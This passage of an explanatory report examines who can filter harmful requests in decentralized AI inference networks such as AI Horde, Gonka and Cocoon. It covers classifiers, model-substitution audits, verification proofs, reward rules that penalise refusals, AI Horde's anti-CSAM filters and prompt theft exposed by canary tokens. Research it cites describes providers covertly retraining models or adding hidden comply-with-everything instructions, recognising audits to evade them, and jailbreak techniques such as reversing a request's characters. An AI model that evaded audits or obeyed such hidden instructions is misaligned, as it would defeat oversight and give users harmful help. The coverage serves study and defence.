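# Who is responsible for safety filtering in decentralized AI inference networks

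## How does decentralized inference work, and where can a safety check sit?

A decentralized inference network sends AI requests to machines owned by many independent operators under shared rules. Inference means running a trained AI model to produce an output, such as a chat reply or an image. Most people get inference from a single company, such as OpenAI, which builds the ChatGPT application, trains the model behind it and controls the servers it runs on. In a decentralized network, separate parties do these jobs, and they often know nothing about each other beyond an account number or a wallet address.

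The networks run mostly open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The networks' builders give various reasons for decentralizing. According to Gonka's *FAQ*, that network exists to reduce dependence on centralized cloud providers and use computing power more efficiently. Other builders emphasize privacy or free public access.

A safety check is any step that keeps a model from giving harmful help or catches people who seek it. Examples include a filter for sexual images of children and a model's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent. A company that runs the whole service can put such checks wherever it likes, and a regulator or an injured person knows whom to approach when one fails. A decentralized network has no such company, so the application developer may assume that the operators screen requests while the operators assume that the application already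 has, and harmful requests may go unscreened.

### One request, from the user and back

AI Horde, a volunteer network for images and text, documents its workings closely enough to follow a single request all the way through.

The user types the request into an application. The application developer, who builds the product that end users see, normally has the fullest view: the text, the earlier conversation and whatever the user gave at sign-up. The developer can rewrite the request, add instructions to it or refuse it. However, as AI Horde explains in its glossary, an application may run on the user's own computer or in a browser. Its developer may then see no requests at all, and a user with some skill can delete any filter from the code. Other applications send requests through an intermediary. For example, a chatbot on the messaging service Discord passes them through the bot owner's server,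 which can read them and keep the user's access key, so AI Horde advises people not to use such services unless they trust the owner.

The gateway comes next. It is a service that takes requests, holds accounts and payments, and decides where each request goes. On AI Horde, one central server does this. According to AI Horde's account of the job lifecycle, the server first checks that the request's settings fall within published limits. It also looks up the user's balance of kudos, the points that volunteers earn by running jobs and that users spend for a better place in the queue. It then splits the request into jobs, so a request for four images becomes four jobs, possibly on four machines. The gateway is the last party that has both the text of the request and the account that sent it.

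The node operator is the person or company whose hardware runs the model. AI Horde calls the software on that hardware a worker. Whenever a worker has room for a job, it contacts the gateway, receives a prompt and a job number, loads the model into memory and runs it. AI Horde tells prospective volunteers that the gateway removes everything that identifies the user before sending the prompt. The operator's machine therefore has no information about who wrote the prompt or what else that person has requested.

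The operator controls the machine. The standard worker software does not show the operator the prompts and answers that pass through it. But SillyTavern's *AI Horde*, a help page for a chat application that connects to the network, warns that an operator could modify the open-source program to log them or to send back offensive answers. An operator could also load a different model from the one the user requested.

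The model then produces its answer. The model developer, which trained and released the model, takes no part at this stage and receives no copy of the request. The worker uploads a finished image to a storage service and reports the job as done. The user's application checks the gateway at intervals and collects the image when it is ready. If a worker abandons a job, the gateway eventually gives it to another worker.

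The protocol designer handles none of the traffic but writes the software and rules by which the network assigns, checks and pays for work. For example, AI Horde's designers chose to send workers prompts without user names, which determines what kinds of checks a volunteer can perform.

A network can also do without a fixed gateway. In the design described in Gonka's architecture documentation, the application sends its request to a random host (Gonka's word for a node operator). Any host can be the receiver, the executor that runs the model or the validator that checks the work, so the same operator may act as the gateway for one request and run the model for the next. Gonka now also has more recognisable gateways. Its *Developer Quickstart* directs developers to community brokers, who open short paid sessions with the network for them, or to running their own gateway. A new gateway must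 first be on an allowlist, which Gonka keeps on its blockchain and changes by vote.

### Kinds of network

What each participant can see depends heavily on the kind of network. AI Horde is a volunteer network. Its operators earn only kudos, which they may trade but not sell. They choose which models to offer and can leave at any time.

Gonka pays its operators, called hosts, in its own coin, GNK, in proportion to the computing capacity they contribute. Hosts must lock up some coins as a deposit to collect the full reward. The deposit gives the network leverage over operators that a volunteer network lacks, but Gonka lists only invalid inference and downtime as grounds for taking part of it, not harmful content. The chain also does not verify what hardware a host uses. Many hosts run several servers behind one front machine, so a single "node" may be many computers. Chutes, another paid network,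 runs on the Bittensor blockchain. Galaxy, a digital-asset company that surveyed the sector in July 2026, describes Chutes as open to anyone with a graphics processor.

Confidential networks try to keep the operator from reading anything by running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. One example is Telegram's Cocoon (Confidential Compute Open Network), which offers graphics-processor owners payment in the cryptocurrency TON and promises users full privacy. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) traces a prompt's path. The user's software encrypts the prompt, any gateway passes it along still encrypted, and a program inside the protected machine decrypts it and hands it to the model. OpenGradient, which offers a similar service, also uses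 a relay that receives the user's internet address but not the readable prompt, while the protected machine receives the prompt without the address. This helps privacy but makes safety filtering harder, because the party that could block a user doesn't know what the user asked.

Split-model networks divide a model across several machines. Petals, a research project that began in 2022, does this so people can run models too large for any one of their machines. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms lists of numbers and passes them to the next. In Petals, each volunteer's machine holds a few consecutive layers. To generate each piece of text, the user's computer turns the text so far into numbers, sends them through a chain of machines that together hold all the layers, and turns the result into the next piece. The machines in the chain receive numbers instead of readable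 text, although a determined operator near the start may be able to reconstruct the words. An ordinary text filter fits easily only on the user's own computer, where the user can remove it.

The Public AI Inference Utility is a borderline case of decentralized inference. Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts open models, describes it as a nonprofit project whose servers run on clusters donated by national and industry partners. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) explains that a load balancer sends each request to one of these clusters, whichever country it is in. Independent institutions own the machines, but one organization runs the application and gateway and vets the models, which include Switzerland's Apertus and Singapore's SEA-LION.

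That makes a filter fairly simple to place, but the team at Public AI still debated whether the router should come before or after the safety filters, according to *Behind the scenes* (Public AI, 2026). They decided to enforce the filters at the router. The filters, which were Amazon's, covered personal data, abuse and attempts to override the model's instructions, and added about 5–8% to the response time.

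### Scale

Decentralized inference is a small part of the AI industry. The most useful measure comes from OpenRouter, a commercial service that sends requests to many competing inference providers and counts the tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Galaxy found that blockchain-based providers had served between 0.5% and 1% of OpenRouter's daily tokens over the three months before its July 2026 survey. Galaxy trades the coins of one of these providers, Venice, so it has an interest in the sector looking healthy, but it still reported a low figure.

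EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026), published in November, reports that the total was 7.5 times its January level. The article does not identify the publisher of the data and names only one of the seven providers, Venice. Venice is a company with its own shareholders, not an operator network, and Miller classes it as a reseller, a gateway that passes prompts on to other firms' machines. It handled about 87 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter in October, which is more than a third of the total if the total counts the same traffic. The 226 billion figure therefore covers firms with ties to cryptocurrency and does not show how much ran on independently owned machines.

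Dividing the seven providers' total by OpenRouter's own total doesn't make sense either. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) put OpenRouter's total at 790 trillion tokens for the month, or about 25 trillion a day, but it is unclear whether the providers' total covers only traffic through OpenRouter. A provider's full traffic can be much larger than its OpenRouter traffic. According to Galaxy, on 23 June Venice reported 100 billion tokens across all its access points, ten times what it processed on OpenRouter.

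The public service's size is easier to estimate, at least at its launch. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* reports an allocation of over 115,000 hours of graphics-processor time for September 2025, across 20 clusters in more than five countries. That is equivalent to about 160 processors running continuously for the month.

### What it means to own a check

"Owning" a safety check can mean three things, which arguments about responsibility often confuse. A party has the ability to run a check when it can read the relevant text, control the software and act on the result. It has a duty to run the check when a law, contract or network rule requires it. It has liability when it must answer for the harm after the check fails, for instance by paying damages or a fine.

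One of these often exists without the others. A volunteer may be able to screen prompts without being required to. An application developer may promise its users a filtered service but rely on operators it cannot supervise. Most confusion about decentralized networks comes from assuming that ability determines the other two.

Ability depends on where in the path the check sits. There are seven places for one:

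- Refusals trained into the model. Before release, the model developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. This check travels with the file to every machine that runs it, but anyone who has the file can train the refusals away again.
- The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that software places ahead of the user's words. Public AI has separate ones for Switzerland and Singapore. It costs almost nothing, and a cleverly worded request can sometimes get round it.
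- The input filter, which checks a request before the model answers it. A blocked request uses no further computing power. The weakness is that an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful answer.
- The choice of model. A network can decline to carry models that lack refusals. AI Horde keeps a list of permitted image models with a digital fingerprint of each file, and Gonka's hosts vote on which models to add.
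- The output check, which examines the answer before it reaches the user. It catches what the input filter could not foresee. With text that appears word by word, the software must either hold the answer back until the check is complete or cut it off partway.
- Account bans. These need a record that ties requests to a person, which node operators on AI Horde never get. Gateways can also ban operators. In November 2026 OpenRouter disconnected three providers after a researcher's test exposed a breach or misuse of users' data. One was apparently Phala, which had been receiving 40 to 75 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter and, as Miller reports, has received none since 11 November.
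- Logging and reporting, which means keeping records and passing serious cases to moderators or the police. It stops nothing in the moment, but without it nobody sees a pattern. It also collides with the promise, common among confidential services, to retain no data.

### How a classifier screens text

Early filters searched for forbidden words, so they blocked harmless fiction and missed harmful requests that used synonyms. Most serious input filters and output checks now rely on a classifier, a second AI model that sorts text into categories. Its developers start with a written policy listing what to catch, such as weapons instructions or sexual content about minors. They label example texts according to the policy and train the model to predict the labels. The trained classifier gives each new text a score between 0 and 1 for each category. Ordinary software then compares the scores with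 a threshold and lets the text through, blocks it or sends it to a human.

Some classifiers are small models with a fixed set of categories, and others are language models. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, takes the policy and the conversation as input and outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" with a code for the category. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as the score. An operator can change what such a classifier flags by editing the policy text, without retraining it, though it works best on categories close to those in its training. For images, AI Horde uses CLIP, a model that measures how closely a picture matches a given phrase.

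Raising a classifier's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful requests through. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be right.

With numbers like these, a gateway that closed an account after one alarm would ban about eleven innocent people for every offender. A ban should require repeated alarms from the same account, and only a party that sees accounts can count them. A node operator who receives scattered, anonymous jobs can block a single prompt but can't tell whether it came from a novelist or from someone making a fortieth attempt to get harmful output.

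A classifier also needs readable text, which limits where it can run in two of the kinds of network. In a confidential network, neither the gateway nor the machine's owner can read the prompt, but a filter can still run on the user's side before encryption, or inside the TEE if whoever writes the code there includes one. In a split-model network, the only practical place for a filter is the user's own computer. Token holders or hosts who vote on a network's rules share the protocol designer's powers.

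The table covers ability alone. "If readable" means that the party can act only when the text reaches it unencrypted and in one piece.

| Control point | Model developer | Application developer | Gateway | Node operator | Protocol designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes, before release | Only by picking another model | Only by limiting the models on offer | Can remove them by altering the model | Only by limiting the permitted models |
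| System prompt | Can recommend one | Yes | If readable | If readable | Can set a default |
| Input filter | Can publish a classifier | Yes, unless the user controls the application | If readable | If readable | Can build one into the software |
| Choice of model | Decides what to release | Picks from what is on offer | Can limit what is on offer | Decides what to load | Can keep a list of permitted models |
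| Output check | Can publish a classifier | Yes, unless the user controls the application | If readable | If readable | Can build one into the software |
| Account bans | No | Its own users | Its account holders, and operators it sends work to | No, where requests arrive anonymously | Can write rules that exclude gateways or operators |
| Logging and reporting | No | Yes, if requests pass through its servers | Accounts always; text if readable | Text if readable, usually without a name | Decides what records the software keeps |

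## Who chooses the model, and can anyone tell which one ran?

Refusals trained into a model help only if that model runs. Whoever picks the model therefore decides much of what a network will refuse, even when the choice seems to be about price or speed. Models differ in what they refuse, and an altered copy may refuse less than the original. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) warns that compressing or retraining a model might accidentally affect its safety. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a reseller can deliberately retrain a model to behave harmfully, or add hidden instructions that get it to comply with harmful requests. Neither team measured how often this happens.

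### Four ways to choose a model

Gonka puts the choice to a vote. According to Gonka's *Proposals* page, as it stood in April 2026, nobody can add a model to the network without a decision on its blockchain. The network's Gonka FAQ fills in the steps:

1. Someone may first post the idea on the code-sharing site GitHub, where active participants discuss it. This step is optional.
2. Anyone with a governance key pays a fee and submits a proposal on the blockchain. Voting opens once the proposal has the minimum deposit.
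3. Hosts vote yes, no, no with veto, or abstain. They can change their votes until voting closes.
4. The result counts only if hosts with at least 33.4% of the voting power take part. The model then needs more than half of the votes, leaving out abstentions. It fails regardless if "no with veto" reaches 33.4% of the non-abstaining vote.
5. If the proposal passes, the network's software makes the change automatically.

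Voting power comes from verified computing work, but only 20% of it counts automatically. A host must lock up coins to activate the rest, apart from an exemption of about six months at the start. If turnout only just reached the minimum and nobody abstained, hosts with about 17% of the voting power could admit a model. Those same hosts would earn money from running it. Neither page makes a safety test a condition of entry, though voters are free to demand one. (Whether voting makes them liable is a separate legal question.)

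When a gateway limits users to a catalogue of models, fewer people decide which models can run. AI Horde's list of permitted image models and Public AI's vetting both work this way, and either could exclude a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. But one name in a catalogue may cover several versions of a model. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), commercial gateways route requests among dozens of providers and acknowledge that the providers differ in quantization. Quantization means storing a model's parameters with fewer bits, which saves memory and usually time but slightly changes the answers.

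With automatic routing, software picks the model or provider for each request. A common form is fallback routing, which sends a request to a second model when the first is overloaded. Miao and colleagues note that if a reseller declares its fallback model, an auditor can estimate how often it gets used. Even so, an application developer who tested only the first model won't know how the second responds to harmful requests.

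Finally, the operator may choose the model. AI Horde's volunteers decide which models to offer, and some proposed networks would let operators run any model and pay them according to how well its answers score. Each operator then makes the safety decision separately.

### Why an operator would swap the model

Model substitution means serving a model other than the one requested. Cai and colleagues list four kinds of substitute: a smaller model from the same family, a quantized copy, a model from another family, and a retrained variant.

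Providers that run a compressed or different model from the one they sell usually do so to save money. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the compressed copy fits on one large graphics processor instead of two. Replacing the model entirely can save more. In September 2026, according to Miao and colleagues, Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra cost $2.20 per million output tokens and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b cost $0.15. If prices roughly follow running costs, a provider that sold the Nvidia model but served the OpenAI one would cut those costs by more than 90%.

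A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes a range of provider behaviour, from an honest provider that uses the right parameters but different software to one that tries to recognise audits and runs the promised model only for those. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) adds that routine updates can change a service's behaviour while the provider still considers it the same model.

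### What outside audits have found

Researchers have mostly audited commercial providers and resellers. Their results show how well a customer can detect model substitution, but not how common substitution is in decentralized networks.

For *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin sent the same prompts to commercial services and to reference copies of Meta's Llama models, then tested whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model. In simulations with about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test typically caught an altered model 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 Llama services from nine providers, at less than $1 per audit, and 11 gave answers that differed from the reference. The test doesn't identify the cause of a difference, and compression, hidden watermarks and software faults can all produce one.

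Cai and colleagues then found that a provider could mostly evade such tests. They trained text classifiers to tell four models' answers from those of quantized copies, but accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name failed too, since a hidden instruction could make it give a different name. Quantization barely changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its quantized copy scored 77.8%. Gao's test was better at detecting quantized versions of large models, but when the quantized copy supplied only a fifth of the answers, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one.

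The closest thing to a 2026 successor is *Real Money, Fake Models*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, which audits "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer well-known models in places where the developers don't sell them. It found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three, with eight models each. The researchers' main tool sends carefully chosen questions and matches the answers against a database of known models. It was right 96% of the time on test services that the researchers had set up themselves.

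Eleven of the 24 combinations (45.8%) matched the wrong model. Two resellers' GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But cost-cutting doesn't explain some of the mismatches. One reseller's GPT-5 mini looked like the larger GPT-5, and another's GPT-4o mini looked like the larger GPT-4o. Those may be test errors or routing quirks, so 45.8% probably overestimates cheating.

Zhang's team also measured safety, which most audits don't. They sent harmful requests disguised with four known jailbreak techniques, and a judge model rated how harmful each answer was, from 0 to 1. With one technique, which reverses the characters of the request, Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the resellers' versions about 0.67. With another, one reseller's version of GPT-5 mini scored 0.04, double the official model's 0.02, but the difference was tiny. The matching tool identified all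 three resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash as the genuine model, so a match did not guarantee the same safety behaviour. The resellers' versions may have given less harmful answers simply because they were worse at reading reversed text, since their accuracy on medical exam questions had also fallen, from 84% to 37%.

The newest test is much cheaper. Miao and colleagues ask a model to pick a random number, letter or colour, because models pick some answers more often than others and the pattern varies between models. An audit asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with a stored reference of 1,000 answers per question. The team tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. In a closer test of four of the models, the audit was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048. However, for some models, even a small change to the settings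 made the audit reject the correct model. A provider may also recognise the unusual questions and send them to the real model. *Ventor-QTest* cites work in which researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to such questions.

### Checks that need the operator's cooperation

A customer who wants to know which model ran has only the returned text to go on. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) points out that stronger methods exist but require the provider to take part. A decentralized network has an advantage here because it can make participation a condition of payment.

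Re-running the work is the most direct method. A language model writes slowly because each token depends on all the earlier ones. A checker who already has the finished answer can feed the prompt and answer through the model in a single pass and recover the same internal values much faster. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, build a full procedure on this:

1. The network records the internal values from the operator's run and picks several other operators as checkers.
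2. Each checker recomputes its part and publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes its result without revealing it.
3. A random draw then decides which numbers the checkers must reveal. A checker who skipped the work can't produce them.
4. A program on the blockchain compares the numbers, allowing for small rounding differences, and settles the matter by majority.
5. An operator who loses can ask for a second round with a larger group.

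Wang's team tested the method on one model with 7 billion parameters. Of 3,584 internal values, 1,240 matched exactly when two different machines ran the full model, but only 29 did when one machine ran a quantized copy. The team reports that verification takes 0.78% of inference time, but the paper's timings show 33 milliseconds of checking for an answer that took 1,278, which is closer to 2.6%. Either figure is low, but the test used short answers from a small model. The method also relies on most checkers across the network being honest, and it shares the prompt with more strangers.

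*DiFR* (2025) uses a simpler form of re-running. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so two honest runs can produce different answers. If the operator and the checker use the same random seed, their answers should be nearly identical. Comparing the answers distinguished a 4-bit quantized model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

Compact fingerprints avoid storing all those internal values. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the operator's software takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes. A checker re-runs the text in one pass and compares its own values with the fingerprint. The method uses the largest values because rounding differences between processors mostly disturb the small ones. Across different hardware and software, honest runs differed in the rough size of at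 most 28 of the 128 values. Hidden changes to the prompt produced at least 67 differences, and different models produced at least 125. With the limit set at 38 differences, the test made no errors.

The gaps in this check are more worrying for safety. An operator can pass it by having a cheap model write the answer and running the expensive one only to produce the fingerprint. Ong's team also found it hard to reliably distinguish a model compressed to 8 bits from the original. They expect small prompt changes and light retraining to be much harder to catch, and light retraining may be enough to weaken a model's refusals.

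Cryptographic proofs require the least trust. The operator supplies a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer from a particular prompt, and anyone can check it without having the model. Until recently, this was very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper proposes a much lighter protocol, in which the operator commits to every internal value in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only those along one path through the model.

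Full proofs have also become faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself, so it suits occasional audits better than everyday chat. The operator must also serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding varies between machines. That version's top-ranked next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg describes, works on a model with about 400 billion parameters and can keep the parameters secret, but by default it checks only one token per proof.

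### Scoring the answer instead

Proof of Quality rates the answers instead of trying to show which model ran. The network picks a few evaluator nodes, which use small scoring models to rate each answer, and pays the operator according to the combined rating. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of combining evaluators' scores, which range from 0 to 10, so that a few dishonest evaluators can't swing the result. In simulations, methods such as taking the median resisted dishonest scores better than a simple average did.

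The ratings are a weak point. In *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) combined six measures into one quality score and compared it with reference judgments of 2,000 answers. The combined score had a correlation of 0.51 with those judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.75 for the best single evaluator. The measure of whether an answer fits the question had a correlation of −0.44. When the unreliable measures were dropped, the combined score did as well as the best evaluator.

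| Method | Reported cost | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running (VeriLLM) | About 1–3% of inference time, plus $0.004 in blockchain fees per check | Most checkers are honest, have the model and can read the prompt |
| Compact fingerprints (TOPLOC) | 0.26 milliseconds per token to create and 81 milliseconds to check, for a 13-billion-parameter model | A trusted checker has the model and can read the prompt |
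| Cryptographic proof (Sable) | 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, and 19 seconds to check on one processor core | The cryptography holds, and the operator serves the whole-number version |
| Evaluator scores (Proof of Quality) | Low, since the scoring models are small | Most evaluators are honest, and their scores track real quality |

### The right model can still give a harmful answer

Verification has some safety value. If a network chose a model because it refuses harmful requests, a good check stops operators from quietly replacing it with one that doesn't. It can also catch an operator who adds a hidden instruction to comply with everything, if the instruction changes the values the model computes internally by enough.

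But none of these methods checks whether the answer was safe. In Zhang's results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most harmful answers to the reversed requests came from Google's own service. If Google had attached a flawless proof to each answer, it would have shown only that the genuine model wrote it. Attestation, the hardware certificate of which code ran, has the same limit unless that code includes a filter.

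An operator who adds a safety instruction to the prompt can fail verification. One of the altered prompts that Ong and colleagues tested instructed the model to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty, and the check flagged it as tampering. An instruction to avoid talking about nerve agents would probably be flagged too, unless the network had made it part of the agreed prompt. On a network such as Gonka, which can take part of a host's deposit for invalid inference, the host could lose money for adding such an instruction.

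### How a reward rule can penalise a refusal

Scoring raises a further problem, because it affects what operators earn. In the rule that Tian and colleagues propose, an operator's reward has four parts: a payment for quality, a deduction for running cost, a penalty if quality falls below a threshold, and a bonus for good answers at low cost. In symbols, with *q* for the evaluators' score divided by 10 and *C* for cost on a scale from 0 to 1:

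reward = *αq* − *βC* − penalty + bonus

The penalty is (*τ* − *q*)² when *q* is below the threshold *τ*, and zero otherwise. The bonus is *ηq*(1 − *C*), up to a cap. The other Greek letters are weights that the network sets.

Suppose a user asks for help making a nerve agent. One operator's model gives thorough instructions and another's refuses. The evaluators judge only helpfulness, so they give the instructions 9 out of 10 and the refusal 2. These scores are invented, because Tian's team tested question answering and summarization, not harmful requests. The example also uses invented weights (*α* = 1, *β* = 0.2, *τ* = 0.6 and *η* = 0.2) and assumes a cost of 0.5 for both operators and a bonus cap too high to matter.

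| | Harmful instructions | Justified refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for quality | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Running cost | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Penalty for low quality | 0 | −0.16 |
| Bonus | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Reward | 0.89 | −0.04 |

The operator whose model refused loses money on the request. An evaluator who thinks the refusal was right also earns less, because the rule pays evaluators for agreeing with the group. If one evaluator gives the refusal 9 and the others give it 2, the median is 2. The dissenter's agreement score is 0.3 instead of 1, and if trust weighting is on, their future scores count for less.

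How much this matters depends on how often models refuse. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, refusing it costs the operator only about 0.1% of its income, which gives it little reason to look for a model without refusals. But many models also refuse some harmless requests, and wrongly refusing 2% of those would cost the operator about another 2%. Operators who can choose their model therefore have a steady incentive to pick one that refuses fewer requests, both harmful and harmless.

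Neither of the two rules published by Tian and colleagues includes safety. The default weights in their combined score are 0.25 for meaning, 0.20 for structure, 0.15 each for the model's general ranking, fit with the question, and agreement among evaluators, and 0.10 for cost-efficiency. A refusal would probably score lower on fit with the question. The designers could easily add safety to this score, because they can add or remove measures without rebuilding the rest. Some other network's rule may include it.

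The measure would be hard to get right. If a network gave full marks for refusing any request that a classifier flags as harmful, for example, operators would also earn full marks for refusing harmless requests flagged by mistake. With the classifier from the earlier example, those would make up more than nine in ten flagged requests.

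## What can node operators filter, and what happens when they cannot read the prompt?

A node operator who can read a prompt can refuse to run it. AI Horde, a volunteer network, gives its workers that ability. Confidential networks such as Cocoon encrypt prompts so that the machine's owner can't read them, which rules out most of the checks an operator could make. These networks have good reason to encrypt prompts, because an operator who can screen them can also steal their contents.

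### AI Horde's filters

The one kind of content AI Horde bans without exception is sexual images of children (child sexual abuse material, or CSAM). *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion*, a blog post by the network's founder, explains how it enforces the ban. The post is undated, but the founder probably wrote it in spring 2023 or earlier, because posts from around May 2023 that appear alongside *Epic AI Horde Documentation Update* already mention an anti-CSAM filter.

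The gateway checks every request before any volunteer receives it. Its software compares the text with a large set of regular expressions, patterns that match particular words and phrases. According to *NSFW filter is back!*, another of the founder's posts, a match flags the sender's account and internet address and logs the request. Volunteers couldn't flag senders themselves, since they never learn who sent a prompt.

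Volunteers can add their own restrictions by entering unwanted words in their worker's blacklist or censorlist. A word on the censorlist switches on a filter for sexual images, even on a worker that otherwise allows them. Volunteers who want no sexual images can leave that filter on. The filter is a separate AI model that takes up graphics memory, and the founder warned that some workers might crash after installing it. Volunteers with that problem had to take on less work or offer fewer models.

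The text filter alone wasn't enough because people kept rewording their requests. AI Horde's founder spent weeks adding patterns, called it "inherently a losing game", and added a check on the finished image. Every worker now uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to scan each image it generates for signs of a child and signs of sexual content. AI Horde permits either one alone, so the worker censors the image only when the scan finds both.

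The scan also adds 0.05 to the relevant CLIP score if the prompt contains a cue that suggests the user wants a child in the picture. Most of the scores fall between 0.13 and 0.22, so the increase is more than half the width of that range. With a hypothetical threshold of 0.20, an image that scores 0.17 would rise to 0.22 and count as showing a child, while one that scores 0.14 would rise to 0.19 and pass. A suspicious word therefore makes the scan stricter but doesn't block the request by itself, so many harmless prompts that contain it can still go through.

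The founder reported "fairly great accuracy" and few false alarms, but gave no error rates. Most mistakes involved anime, a style in which adult women often look very young. An earlier version censored nude pictures of pregnant women until the founder corrected it. The founder never expected to catch everything and hoped only to frustrate offenders enough that they would leave.

AI Horde's FAQ still covers both the text filter and the image scan, so the network probably still uses them, though the numbers may have changed since 2023. Both target CSAM. The founder wrote that the network had almost no other filters, so a request for help with a weapon would probably reach a worker unless the volunteer running it had blocked such requests. The posts describe no equivalent scan for written answers.

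### Should each volunteer decide?

The founder's post drew a long argument in its comments. One critic claimed that invented images harm no child and might draw offenders away from real abuse material, but cited no studies. The critic also proposed making the filter a setting and sending blocked requests to workers willing to run them, arguing that if the operators are really volunteers, they can decide for themselves which risks to take.

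The founder kept the filter network-wide, replying that volunteers would face "very real risks" if anyone found images indistinguishable from CSAM on their machines. The founder said the same applied to the network's own servers and called this an existential risk. Another commenter agreed, adding that the law on generated images was unclear and that the critic should complain to lawmakers instead of programmers.

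The founder had the better argument about choice. A volunteer who accepts the risk can't accept it for everyone else who handles the job, including whoever runs the gateway that takes the request and the service that stores the image until the user collects it. The critic's objection to the filter's scope was stronger. The filter also blocks drawings that nobody would mistake for a photograph, which the critic thought posed no legal danger. The founder didn't respond to that point, although some countries ban such drawings too.

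Volunteers can currently make their own workers stricter than the network requires, but they have no setting to make them more lenient. They could remove the image scan from the open-source worker software, but the gateway would still check the text. The founder pointed out that anyone can take the code and run a separate, uncensored network.

AI Horde's founder was much less willing to police applications. In a post about paid services built on the network, the founder wrote that AI Horde does not control how others connect to it, and that the cost of moderating everyone would force it to close. The anti-CSAM filter was one of a few exceptions. It runs at the gateway and on the workers, so it covers every application, including those whose developers do no filtering.

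### Operators who can read prompts can also steal them

Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, tested what happens to readable prompts. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the company's researchers planted fake secrets in about two million prompts and sent them to AI services. The secrets were unique web links and login keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. Each appeared in only one place, so if anyone used one, the researchers could tell which prompt had leaked. Security specialists call such bait a canary token.

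The test ran from July to November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), attackers had broken into three inference providers, starting in mid-July, and none of the three knew until the researchers told them. In the largest theft, the attackers took every test prompt sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. They even got requests that the provider had rejected before a model ran, so rejecting a request didn't keep its contents safe.

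In a finding closer to decentralized inference, sellers on a marketplace that Dragos did not name offered models at the lowest prices, turned on request logging and kept the data. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, working from a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. One stolen key had reached the marketplace through a router run by another company, which was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers. The researchers also found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. The tokens could have been harmless, but hidden text can change what a model refuses.

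A third case shows how a safety measure can break a privacy promise. Systems at a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos also left unnamed, opened the links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models. That included about two-thirds of the prompts marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", which is supposed to mean the provider doesn't store the prompt. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), by the anoni.net community, reports an explanation from the Chinese company MiniMax. It said its security monitoring system had extracted links from some requests, including some marked for zero retention, stored them in security logs and visited some automatically. MiniMax has since deleted the recorded links and switched the mechanism off on the routes it has confirmed.

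A filter can read a prompt without storing it, but many security systems record what they find so that staff can investigate. A provider that promises zero retention has to decide in advance whether those records count as retained data.

On 22 November, the gateway OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's version of one model. Some of those withdrawals were precautionary. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems, and it is adapting the canary test to run regular checks itself. It didn't name the three providers, but Miller says they were "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. The removed providers aren't necessarily the three that the attackers had broken into, since OpenRouter was also acting on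 evidence that providers had ignored their own data policies.

### How an encrypted prompt reaches the model

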